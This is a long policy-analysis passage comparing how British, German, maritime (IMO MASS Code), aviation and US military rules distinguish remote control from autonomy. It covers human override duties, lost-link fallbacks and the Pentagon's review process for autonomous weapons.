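Whether a van is legally travelling autonomously depends on why a worker is watching it. Two workers might look at identical pictures, one to catch thieves and the other to catch driving errors, and only the second worker's monitoring would mean that the van was not travelling autonomously. A court would probably have to infer the purpose from the company's instructions and from whether the worker had a stop button.

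The rules are less clear when a company adds a watcher whom its vehicle doesn't need. The Law Commission had suggested that a vehicle could still be self-driving if the person at the screen was not *required* to monitor it for safety. Under the Act's wording, however, the vehicle's status depends on whether anyone is monitoring it. If the Act is read literally, a company that tells a worker to keep a finger over the stop button as a precaution during a service's first month could not count that month's travel as autonomous. In Germany the same worker could apparently remain a technical supervisor, since a supervisor may switch the vehicle off at any time and is not forbidden to watch it.

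The British test might therefore discourage companies from using extra human checks. But it also stops a company from passing off a vehicle that needs a watchful human as one that drives itself. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously in a safe and legal way, so its safety can't depend on a person who may be bored or asleep. That protection probably matters more than the loss of some extra checks.

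### One van, two drivers

Suppose a remote driver takes an empty van across town to a depot. At the gate, the van's software takes over and drives it along a public road to a warehouse. The table shows who is responsible at each point. The British column combines the 2024 Act with the Law Commission's proposals, because the Act alone does not provide a licence for the remotely driven part of the trip.

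| Stage | Germany | Britain, if the proposals became law |
|---|---|---|
| Remote drive to the depot | The operator is the driver; the keeper and the operator may both be liable to a victim | The operator is the driver, with a defence for problems beyond their control; the insurer pays a victim |
| Handover at the gate | The operator is the driver until no longer controlling the van or obliged to | The operator is the driver until they stop controlling it and stop watching in order to intervene; the insurer pays regardless |
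| Self-driving to the warehouse | No driver; the keeper is liable and a technical supervisor answers requests | No driver; the company behind the self-driving system answers for how it drives, a licensed operator oversees it, and the insurer pays a victim |

In Germany, the van would need approval for both modes, and the approved area for each mode would have to include the gate. The keeper is liable to a victim throughout, so an injured cyclist could claim without showing which mode the van was in. The mode could still affect the amount, because the Road Traffic Act limits a keeper's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries in one accident to €5 million in general, but to €10 million when an automated or autonomous function was in use. The difference would matter only in a very serious crash, and the limits don't apply if the victim can prove fault.

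It is harder to say who could be fined or prosecuted for something that happens at the gate. Suppose the operator presses a button to hand over to the software while the van is moving, but the software rejects the handover because a sensor is dirty. The operator sees the van continue straight ahead and assumes that the software is driving. Two seconds later, the van hits a parked car. The operator was no longer controlling the van, so the answer depends on whether they were still "obliged" to. They probably were, since the software had not taken over, but a court might hesitate to punish someone whose screen wrongly showed that the handover had worked.

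The ordinance in the Bundesgesetzblatt covers a planned end to remote driving and a takeover by a person in the vehicle, but not a handover to software. The log it requires has an entry for a takeover by a person but none for a takeover by an automated system. It records when remote driving ended to the nearest second. An investigator could compare that time with the records of the autonomous function, but a van at 30 km/h travels about eight metres in a second. The handover would be safer and easier to investigate if the van had to stop at the gate and the operator remained responsible until the software confirmed that it had control.

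In Britain, the handover to the software may last longer than intended. A conscientious operator would watch the van leave the gate, ready to stop it if the software made a mistake. While they watched, the van would not be travelling autonomously under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, and the operator would still be its driver under the Law Commission's definition. Operators would therefore have an incentive to look away at once, because their responsibility as driver would end sooner. The Commission's proposed defence would reduce the problem by protecting a careful operator from blame for an error they could not have caught, but it would not remove that incentive.

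British law has detailed plans for a handover to a person on board, called the user-in-charge. The vehicle must give that person a clear warning and enough time to understand the situation. A remote driver can't be a user-in-charge, because a user-in-charge has to be in the vehicle. The Law Commission noted that handovers between self-driving software and remote drivers were unregulated and that each developer dealt with them in its own way. It solved the problem of compensation with a single insurance policy and left the details of those handovers to future rules.

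### What had become law by late 2026

Parliament has adopted only part of the British scheme. The 2024 Act regulates companies responsible for self-driving systems and licensed operators of vehicles with nobody in charge on board, but it has no separate licence for organisations that use only remote drivers. Its main provisions were still not in force a year after it passed, as the law firm SHMA explained in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

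Until the proposed insurance rules become law, how the British victim in the van example can claim compensation depends on whether the van was driving itself. If it was, the 2018 Act makes the insurer pay without proof of fault. Otherwise, the victim has to show that the remote driver or their employer was negligent.

Germany has moved faster on remote driving. Its ordinance has been in force for a year, and *Zuständigkeiten im Vollzug der Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* names the Bavarian authorities that will carry it out. The older route of individual exemptions stays open until 31 December 2026, after which the ordinance takes priority.

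Critics object that Germany has treated remote driving only as a stage on the way to autonomy. According to Bird & Bird, the transport ministry at first regarded it as a "bridge technology", and many interest groups want a permanent place for it in the Road Traffic Act. The ministry made its rules under a power to grant temporary exceptions for experiments, which a conference of federal and state transport ministers had said in October 2024 was unsuitable. Rules made under that power must also prevent risks to road safety, and Bird & Bird questions whether any rules can do so when data may arrive late or not at all.

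The industry is divided over whether remote driving is a bridge to autonomy. The freight forwarders' association DSLV called it a bridge in its entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *Entwurf einer Straßenverkehr-Fernlenkverordnung* (2024). Vay, which in December 2022 obtained an exemption to drive cars remotely in part of Hamburg with nobody on board, told the Law Commission's readers that its approach was "teledrive-first", with autonomous functions to follow. But a business that delivers hire cars to customers who then drive them doesn't need autonomy. It saves money because the delivery driver doesn't have to travel back. Such a business could be useful for decades, or could disappear as soon as self-driving cars can deliver themselves more cheaply.

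The ordinance does not require a vehicle to become autonomous, and Taylor Wessing describes remote driving as a different mode with its own rules. The ordinance treats remote driving as a step toward autonomy mainly through its expiry date. A company that buys vehicles and trains staff now cannot know whether it may still use them in 2031. A trial period is reasonable when so little is known about crash risk, and keepers must commission independent research into safety and whether the rules are suitable. However, the final report is due 36 months after a vehicle's registration, so for any vehicle registered after November 2027, it will arrive after the ordinance has expired. For those vehicles, parliament will have only the yearly interim reports when it decides what comes next.

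## Ships and aircraft with nobody on board

Germany regulates remote driving and self-driving separately, but in May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for ships, adopted a single code for remote control and autonomy. Aviation has no common approach. American law puts every aircraft without a pilot on board in one category, while international and European rules both distinguish remote control from autonomy but draw the line in different places.

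### Four degrees of autonomy

Between 2018 and 2021, the IMO reviewed its treaties to find which would obstruct ships with few or no crew. The review used four degrees of autonomy, two of which cover remotely controlled ships.

| Degree | Who or what runs the ship | Crew on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | The crew, with some automated processes that may run unsupervised at times | Yes, ready to take control |
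| Two | People at another location | Yes, available to take control |
| Three | People at another location | No |
| Four | The ship's own operating system, which makes decisions by itself | Not specified |

The degree numbers don't rank ships by how automated they are. A barge that someone on shore steers with a joystick is at degree three, while a container ship whose software follows the whole route as its officers watch is only at degree one. SAE International avoids this problem for road vehicles by giving remote driving no level. A ship can also pass through several degrees on one voyage, for example if an operator on shore steers it out of harbour and software then takes it across the open sea.

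The new rules, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), replace the degrees with "modes of operation". A function of the ship is autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and the mode may change from one phase of a voyage to the next. This fits what the industry now expects to build. In *MASS Momentum* (2026), Kei, a vice president at the ship-certification company ABS, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards a mixture of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported ones.

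### Why one code covers both

IMO's older treaties, above all the safety convention known as SOLAS, were written for ships with at least a minimum crew on board. Steering from the shore can remove that crew just as software can, leaving nobody to fight a fire in the engine room, free a jammed anchor or pull a swimmer out of the water. The code has chapters on each of these subjects, and most of their requirements don't depend on who or what is steering.

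The code applies to cargo ships that can run autonomously or by remote control, when the country that registers the ship finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes warships. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses a late draft, notes that the code can apply even when there is a crew on board.

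IMO defines an autonomous ship as one that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". This doesn't describe a ship that people on shore steer all the way, since it needs human interaction the whole time. Another clause includes such ships by applying the term to any ship the code covers. The mismatch is small in practice, because the code expects even a remotely steered ship to have a fallback.

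Although the two modes share a category, each ship needs a "concept of operations" that distinguishes them. This document lists which functions are autonomous and which are remote, whether a person or software performs each one, and who supervises it and from where. On one ship, software might watch for fires, an operator on shore might steer, and a small crew might look after the engines. A summary of this division of labour accompanies the ship's safety certificate. Senator Markey's planned bill takes the same function-based approach to robotaxis, on a much smaller scale.

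### The master and the remote operations centre

Every ship under the code has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and in every mode. The master may work on board or at a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be in charge at a time. A new master must have enough time to become familiar with the situation before taking over.

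This gives a much clearer answer about responsibility than the American robotaxi laws do. If software steers a cargo ship onto a reef, an investigator knows which person to question first. But the master may not have been able to prevent the accident. The code requires the master to have the means to intervene, including a simple, independent override that takes effect immediately. Under the code, operators are also expected to be "always" able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. Experience with Patriot crews suggests that people who mostly watch can't meet that standard for long. The code directs companies to design watchkeeping so that operators stay attentive, but it doesn't specify how.

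The remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators must meet at least the international qualification standard for seafarers and have extra training in remote operation. Their displays must show the state of the connection, which systems they can control, and where the ship is being controlled from. Only one place may control the ship at a time, and control must not lapse during a transfer. Germany's ordinance has no comparable rule for handing a car over to its software.

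The code sets no limit on the number of ships per operator. Each ship needs its own minimum staffing document, and a centre with several ships needs a combined plan that every country concerned has approved. If a centre with approval for one ship adds a second, the authorities may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval. CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, describes a stricter practice for uncrewed vessels, in which a remote operator can control only one at a time. IMO's approach allows for the difference in workload between a ship in mid-ocean and one in a crowded strait, but it also gives a company that wants to cut staff more room to negotiate with a lenient flag state.

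### Communications and fallback

The maritime code requires a connection good enough for safe operation, taking delay, bandwidth and reliability into account, and leaves the details to each approval. Unlike Germany's ordinance on remote driving, it gives no figure for acceptable delay.

This makes sense for ships in open water. At 12 knots, a ship moves about three metres during a half-second delay, and a large cargo ship takes many minutes to stop anyway. Losing the link is more serious than a delay, because in ten minutes without commands the same ship would travel two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres).

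The connection must therefore keep its full capacity after any single failure, such as the loss of one antenna. If capacity falls, the system must send the most important data first. Operators must monitor the connection's performance, and the ship needs a planned response if the connection becomes too weak.

The code arranges these responses in steps. If one function stops working as designed but the ship can still operate safely within its limits, the ship is in a "degraded state" and may carry on. If it can no longer stay within those limits, it must enter a "fallback state", which its designers have defined and tested in advance. It must notify its operators when it does so. If the fallback fails too, the company's contingency plans apply.

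Suppose an operator on shore is steering a small cargo ship towards a harbour when both of its links fail. Stopping the engines may be a good fallback in the open sea, but a ship close to rocks could drift onto them. Dropping anchor might be better there, so the code requires anchoring equipment that can work autonomously or remotely during a fallback. But an anchored ship could obstruct a shipping lane. A ship may therefore need several fallbacks, and software on board must choose among them based on the ship's position, the weather and the traffic.

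If software had been steering, the loss of the links might leave the ship in only a degraded state, because the software could still detect other ships and avoid them. But the master on shore would no longer be able to intervene, and the code requires that ability in every mode. Whether the ship may continue to the harbour depends on what its designers and the authorities agreed beforehand.

The code also covers a case in which the link works but the ship should stop following commands sent over it. If intruders take over the operations centre, the company needs a separate way to cut the centre off. The ship then enters a fallback state or takes commands from another location. Fuller autonomy offers some protection, since a ship that can operate on its own can safely ignore a suspicious command.

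### A voluntary code until at least 2032

IMO adopted the code at a meeting in London from 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code is voluntary, and its clauses use "should" rather than "must". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the organisation expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

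Several national delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, as IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records. The committee kept the 2030 target but accepted that the date might have to change. Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase" in which countries try the code and report the results. In May, the working group ran out of time to design this phase and left it for the committee's next session, in December 2026.

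The delegations also disagreed about substance. Some thought the code didn't adequately cover the networks on which remote ships depend, and wanted an oversight mechanism like the one for maritime distress signals. One objected that there was too little experience to decide whether an operations centre could legally count as part of the ship's bridge. The adopted text allows a government to treat the centre as part of the bridge, so that the international rules for officers on watch may also apply to people on shore. Another delegation wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability for ships with more autonomy, which would make someone pay without proof of fault. If IMO ever adopts such a rule, it will have to define the boundary between remote control and autonomy much more sharply than the code does.

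### Three definitions of a pilotless aircraft

US federal law defines an unmanned aircraft as one that flies "without the possibility of direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft". A remote pilot's commands don't come from within or on the aircraft, so the definition covers a drone that a person steers by video as well as one that flies itself. It would also cover an air taxi carrying passengers if they had no access to the controls.

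The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), IMO's counterpart for aviation, also started with one broad category. Its founding treaty of 1944 bars any aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" from flying pilotless over another country without that country's permission. In 2011, an ICAO circular distinguished remotely piloted aircraft, which have a pilot at a station elsewhere, from autonomous aircraft, which do "not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". ICAO expected that only remotely piloted aircraft could join ordinary air traffic in the foreseeable future, because it considered the pilot's role essential to safe and predictable flight among other aircraft.

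The European Union's 2019 drone regulation calls an operation, rather than an aircraft, autonomous if the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". A drone that follows a preset route while a pilot watches, ready to change its course, is flying automatically but not autonomously. The EU's aviation safety agency doesn't allow autonomous operation in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation.

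The EU test depends on whether a pilot can intervene, however sophisticated the software is. A simple drone that follows a fixed list of positions would be autonomous if it had no radio link, while a drone that plans its own route and avoids birds would not be if a pilot could stop it. Britain's test for self-driving cars is stricter, because someone watching the car can be enough to make it non-autonomous, even if they never touch the controls.

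A lost link shows how differently the definitions work.

| Situation | US law | ICAO | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distant pilot steers by video | Unmanned | Remotely piloted | Not autonomous |
| The aircraft follows a preset route and a pilot can intervene | Unmanned | Remotely piloted | Not autonomous |
| The link fails for several minutes | Unmanned | Still a remotely piloted aircraft, but temporarily operating without its pilot | Autonomous, if one reads the words literally |
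| The design gives nobody a way to intervene | Unmanned | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Under a literal reading of the EU definition, an aircraft operates autonomously whenever it loses its link. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since the same regulation excuses the pilot of a low-risk drone from the duty to maintain control when the link fails. But the literal reading is accurate, because only the aircraft itself can control where it goes until the link returns.

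### From pilots to companies

The American definition doesn't separate teleoperation from autonomy, but a proposed American rule would favour one of them. Under Part 107, the current rules for small drones, a licensed remote pilot normally has to keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time. A company that wants to fly further needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight. It would replace a waiver system that AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) calls cumbersome. Part 107 would remain for simpler flights, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

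The proposal moves responsibility from a pilot to an organisation. A company would need a permit or, for larger aircraft and more complex work, a certificate. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* explains that it would also need approval for the area where it flies and would normally have to stay below 400 feet. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) adds that the company would have to design its own training, keep detailed records, make sure its staff are fit for work and protect its systems from hackers. Some staff would have to pass a federal security check.

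None of those staff would need a pilot's licence. An operations supervisor would be responsible for all the company's flights, and flight coordinators would monitor individual ones. The aircraft would fly themselves, and a coordinator would give simple commands, such as to return or land, instead of steering with a joystick. This supervisory control makes large fleets practical. A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 active aircraft. A companion rule, Part 146, would regulate outside firms that supply services such as data for keeping different companies' drones apart.

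There is a good case for this shift. If a drone's software misjudges the wind and drops a parcel through a greenhouse roof, punishing a coordinator who was watching a dozen flights would do little to prevent the next accident. The company chose the software and the staffing, so it can fix them. But the change removes a safeguard. A licensed pilot has a duty to refuse an unsafe flight and could lose the licence for ignoring that duty. An unlicensed coordinator risks less by obeying a manager's order to fly anyway and has less standing to refuse.

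By late 2026 the rule was overdue. President Trump had ordered the FAA to finish it earlier that year, by 1 February according to DroneXL (2026). The FAA sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, but its contents were not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The office still had it on 3 December, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final rule may therefore differ from the proposal.

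### Who gives way

DroneXL attributes the delay mainly to a dispute over right of way. Small drones currently must give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to a Part 108 drone. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft taking off or landing at airports and heliports, the controlled airspace around busier airports, and the most densely populated areas.

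Drone companies benefit because it is much easier to detect other aircraft from their broadcasts than with cameras. But under the proposal, the pilot of an old light aircraft with no transmitter would have to avoid a drone that may be almost invisible until it is close. If the two approach head-on at a combined 150 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 77 metres a second. The FAA reopened its consultation on this point in January 2026, and a later report by Congress's audit office found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

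Under the maritime code, by contrast, an uncrewed ship has no privilege over a conventional one and must follow the same collision regulations. It can do so partly because ships are large and slow and usually have minutes rather than seconds to avoid each other.

Neither rule depends on whether a person or software is in control. In the air, a remote pilot with delayed video would struggle to avoid a fast aircraft by hand, so a remotely piloted drone needs automatic detection almost as much as an autonomous one. At sea, the skipper of a fishing boat has to decide whether to turn without knowing who or what is steering the vessel ahead. If the rule depended on that, the skipper would have to find out first.

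The uncrewed vessel X-18 and a boat that carries wind-farm crews collided in the North Sea on 19 September 2025, and Britain's marine accident investigator, the MAIB, opened an investigation. CHIRP describes a near miss with an uncrewed vessel in a busy port and advises that even a well-planned operation creates risk where there is little room to manoeuvre.

### Two lost links

On 17 January 2023, a Tekever AR5 surveillance drone was flying over the English Channel when a fault in its satellite antenna cut its communications. The remote pilot had no direct control for several minutes. The aircraft followed its contingency procedure and flew a holding pattern until the link returned, then finished its flight normally. Britain's air accident investigator, the AAIB (2023), reported the event and classed it as a serious incident. The operator said future versions would switch on a satellite backup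 automatically whenever fewer than two links were available.

The holding pattern worked, but conditions were favourable because the drone was inside a temporary danger area, a block of airspace that other aircraft are warned to avoid. In shared airspace, circling in one place for several minutes is safe only if air traffic controllers know about it and can move other aircraft out of the way.

Civil lost-link procedures are designed above all to be predictable. In the United States, a drone that has lost its link can transmit the transponder code 7400 to alert controllers that its pilot can no longer command it. The operator has already programmed the drone's response and tied it to the flight plan, so controllers can find out where it will go. Software that improvised a better route could make things worse, because controllers wouldn't know where the drone was going.

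Crewless ships are still rare, and the clearest published example of a lost link at sea involves a small drone flown from a ship. On 17 April 2017 a pilot launched the drone, a Falcon 8, for inspection work in the North Sea. It hovered correctly about 20 metres from the ship and held its position when the pilot switched on satellite navigation. At about 30 metres it appeared to enter an emergency mode called "Come Home High", which indicated that it had lost its link, according to the AAIB.

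The drone needed a planned response even though the pilot had followed the company's procedures and the drone was only a few ship's widths away. A drone can usually return to its takeoff point over land, but at sea the ship may have moved on, leaving only water at the recorded position. A fallback that works well in one setting can fail in another, which is a good reason to test it, as the maritime code requires.

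A remotely controlled aircraft needs a plan for losing its link more urgently than an autonomous one does, since the autonomous aircraft may be able to complete its task without the link. But the autonomous aircraft still needs an instruction for what to do if the link fails, because nobody can then tell it that a runway has closed or that a rescue helicopter is crossing its path. The choice between carrying on and turning back mostly affects traffic safety for a delivery drone, but for an armed drone it may determine whether a person or a machine selects the target.

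### Where a shared category loses information

Putting teleoperation and autonomy in one category works well for collision rules and for the duty to have a fallback, because both pose the same danger to other people. It works less well for rules about the people in control, because training and working hours that suit a ship's remote helmsman may be wrong for someone who supervises an autonomous ship. The code deals with this by matching staffing to each ship's list of functions, but the result depends heavily on how carefully each government checks the list.

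Accident statistics pose a similar problem. The code requires ships to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both the remote commands and the software's decisions, so an investigator of a single accident should be able to tell which mode the ship was in. Comparing the two modes across hundreds of accidents depends on the reporting form for the experience-building phase, which IMO's working group has yet to design. If the form has no field for the mode at the time of the accident, IMO could reach 2030 without knowing whether remotely steered ships crash more often than autonomous ones.

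## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

Most rules for ships and aircraft classify a machine by where its operator is or whether the operator can step in. The US military instead classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A missile fired by a pilot in the cockpit is in the same category as one fired by a pilot on another continent, if each pilot chose the target. A weapon that selects its own target is in a different category, even if its crew is sitting beside it.

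The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and the current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds only that department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. Human Rights Watch points out in a review that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

### Four definitions and a list of exclusions

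The directive defines a remotely operated platform as a vehicle, vessel or aircraft "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform". A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Patriot's automatic mode fits this last definition.

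"Remotely operated" describes the vehicle and the other terms describe the weapon, so any combination is possible. For example, a fully crewed warship may carry a gun that selects its own targets, while a boat steered from shore may carry one that fires only at targets the operator has chosen.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had a broader term, "unmanned platform", for anything without its operator on board. The two definitions cover different machines, although Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, treats the new vocabulary as a slight change in *Noteworthy* (2023), his annotation of the newer directive. A drone that flies itself was an unmanned platform in 2012, but it isn't a remotely operated one now because nobody is actively controlling it. The newer glossary therefore separates teleoperated vehicles from autonomous ones, although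 hardly anything else in the directive depends on the difference.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, mines, unexploded munitions or systems that aren't weapons. It also leaves out munitions that an operator guides by hand.

### Three weapons

The directive doesn't apply to manually guided munitions, and it lists wire guidance as an example. With a wire-guided missile, the gunner keeps the sight on a target such as a tank, and steering commands travel down a thin wire trailing behind the missile until it hits. This is close to pure teleoperation, and a policy on autonomy has little to add to it. The same exclusion would arguably cover an explosive drone that a pilot flies by video into a truck.

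A Reaper crew in Nevada might decide to attack a truck and launch a missile that homes in on it. The aircraft is a remotely operated platform, and the weapon system is semi-autonomous because the missile is meant to hit only the truck the crew chose. The system is still semi-autonomous if software finds and tracks the truck, brings it to the crew's attention and times the shot. Human Rights Watch also classes remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous. If the crew guides the missile by holding a laser on the truck, the directive does not cover the missile, because it counts as manually guided, but it still covers any autonomous functions in the armed aircraft.

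The directive would put the Reaper in the same category if its crew were on board, and the delay in their video doesn't affect the category. The category guarantees that a person chose the target, but not that the person had a clear view.

A munition that can choose a new target after launch is harder to classify. Suppose an operator sends one against a column of six tanks, and it turns from a burning tank to an intact one in the same column. It is still semi-autonomous, because the Department of Defense counts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group. If the munition may attack any tank of that model it finds, it is autonomous, because a type of target isn't a specific target group. Scharre considers the definition of this term, which was new in 2023, the most significant clarification in the text.

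Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, tests the definition with a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If a drone then finds a single tank in a nearby wood, it is unclear whether the commander or the drone selected it. The directive requires an attack to stay within the time and area that the commander intended, which limits how far the drones may search, but it doesn't settle whether the tanks still count as a group after they scatter.

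Homing missiles that lock on after launch raise a similar difficulty. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. The classification thus depends on a probability that crews can misjudge. The Patriot interceptor that hit the Navy F/A-18 in 2003 had been launched to intercept a ballistic missile.

### The senior review

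Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

Before a weapon enters development, reviewers check that its design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keeps each attack within a set time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and things that aren't targets. They also require a preliminary legal review and plans for realistic tests. Before the weapon is fielded, they require test results showing, for example, that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unexpected.

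The directive exempts four kinds of system from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act as autonomous ones
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
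- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Scharre gives aircraft and vehicles as examples, which usually have people inside. The Tornado that Patriot shot down, for example, would have been a materiel target.

Scharre also points out that the 2012 exemption for defensive weapons required them to be on the ship or at the base they were protecting, where people could switch off a faulty one by hand. The 2023 text drops that requirement and adds the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, so a supervised weapon may now be far from its supervisor, who would need a communications link to stop it. The definition of a supervised weapon assumes that the operator can intervene, but the directive has no specific rule for what such a weapon should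 do if the link fails.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Under the 2012 text, three officials had to request a waiver together, and the waiver could not cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of four officials can request a waiver, and the directive no longer has the sentence that excluded the legal review from waivers. That second change probably matters less than it seems, because another part of the directive requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the military buys or modifies.

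Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Four years later the department told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress now knows more than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and send them a yearly report on autonomous weapons through 2029. A law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires it to tell Congress about waivers.

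### A requirement for judgment, but no ban

The directive does not forbid weapons that act without a human decision, though many people believe it does. In 2021 an Army colonel responsible for drone defence said that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

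The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service explains that it doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

Human Rights Watch objects that nobody outside the Pentagon can say which level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. It wants a ban on weapons that select targets without meaningful human control, and on autonomous weapons that target people. It also criticises the 2023 revision for deleting several references to control, and for replacing the requirement to "ensure" that weapons behave reliably with a requirement to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

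The objection to vagueness is the strongest of these. The Pentagon could set different minimum levels of human judgment for different weapons without publishing anything secret. A single level would not suit both a gun that has four seconds to stop a missile and a drone that can circle over a road for an hour. The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is less troubling, since no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail. Human Rights Watch also worries that the revised definition of an "unintended engagement" no longer covers accidental harm around a target. The new wording is narrower, but it still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

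### What became of the lost-link rule

The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. If a crew told a drone to attack one truck and jamming then cut the link, the drone could still attack that truck, but not another one. A 2017 reissue made only administrative changes and kept the rule.

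The 2023 directive omits the 2012 directive's lost-link rule. In its place, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone deliberately designed to choose its own targets whenever it is jammed has such a mode, so it needs senior approval. It would also have needed approval under the 2012 directive, because a weapon that broke the lost-link rule lost its exemption from review, though it was not banned.

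The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive differ in how they address unintended behaviour. The 2012 version required designers of a semi-autonomous armed drone to ensure that it wouldn't attack a new target if it lost its link. The 2023 version covers this danger only through general requirements. The weapon must be robust enough to keep failures to an acceptable level, and the glossary lists poor communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits must break it off or get more input from an operator, and if the link is down, it can only break it off.

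Those clauses give a good deal of protection, and the drafters may have thought they made the older sentence redundant. Scharre doesn't mention the deletion in his notes on the changes he found most significant. But a specific rule is easier to test than a general one. An engineer can cut the link a thousand times on a test range and count how often the weapon attacks a new target. Agreeing on an acceptable level of failure is much harder. Jamming has also become routine in Ukraine, so the deleted sentence covered a situation that is now common for armed drones.

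### Weapons that could act alone but may not

The directive's definitions of semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets on its own, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can choose and engage its own targets but is intended to engage only those an operator has selected meets both definitions.

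Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning one who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator has to approve each attack. A weapon that could arguably run as an autonomous system is therefore used as a semi-autonomous one because of its settings and its users' procedures.

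Scharre reads the 2023 text as requiring a review of any weapon that has an autonomous mode. This requirement is clear enough when the control panel has a switch marked "automatic", but less clear when the software can operate autonomously and the military has never approved that use, because the exemption depends on the modes the military *intends* to use. Under a literal reading, such a weapon could be exempt from the senior review. Commanders must then get approval before they use or modify it in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

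Classifying weapons by intended use keeps the number of reviews manageable. Many guided weapons already carry a camera, a computer and software that recognises targets, so a test based only on what they might do after a software change would require three busy officials to review a large part of the arsenal. But a weapon's intended use, and therefore its category, can change quickly. If enemy jamming is defeating a unit's drones, its commander has a strong motive to let them choose their own targets, and the officials may then be asked to waive a review they could have done in peacetime. One solution would be to require the review whenever soldiers in the field can enable the autonomous mode without new software from the manufacturer.

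SAE International's driving levels have the same weakness, but an injured cyclist's lawyer may be able to obtain the car company's records and learn which mode the car was in. The public is much less likely to learn this about a weapon.

### A more demanding British definition

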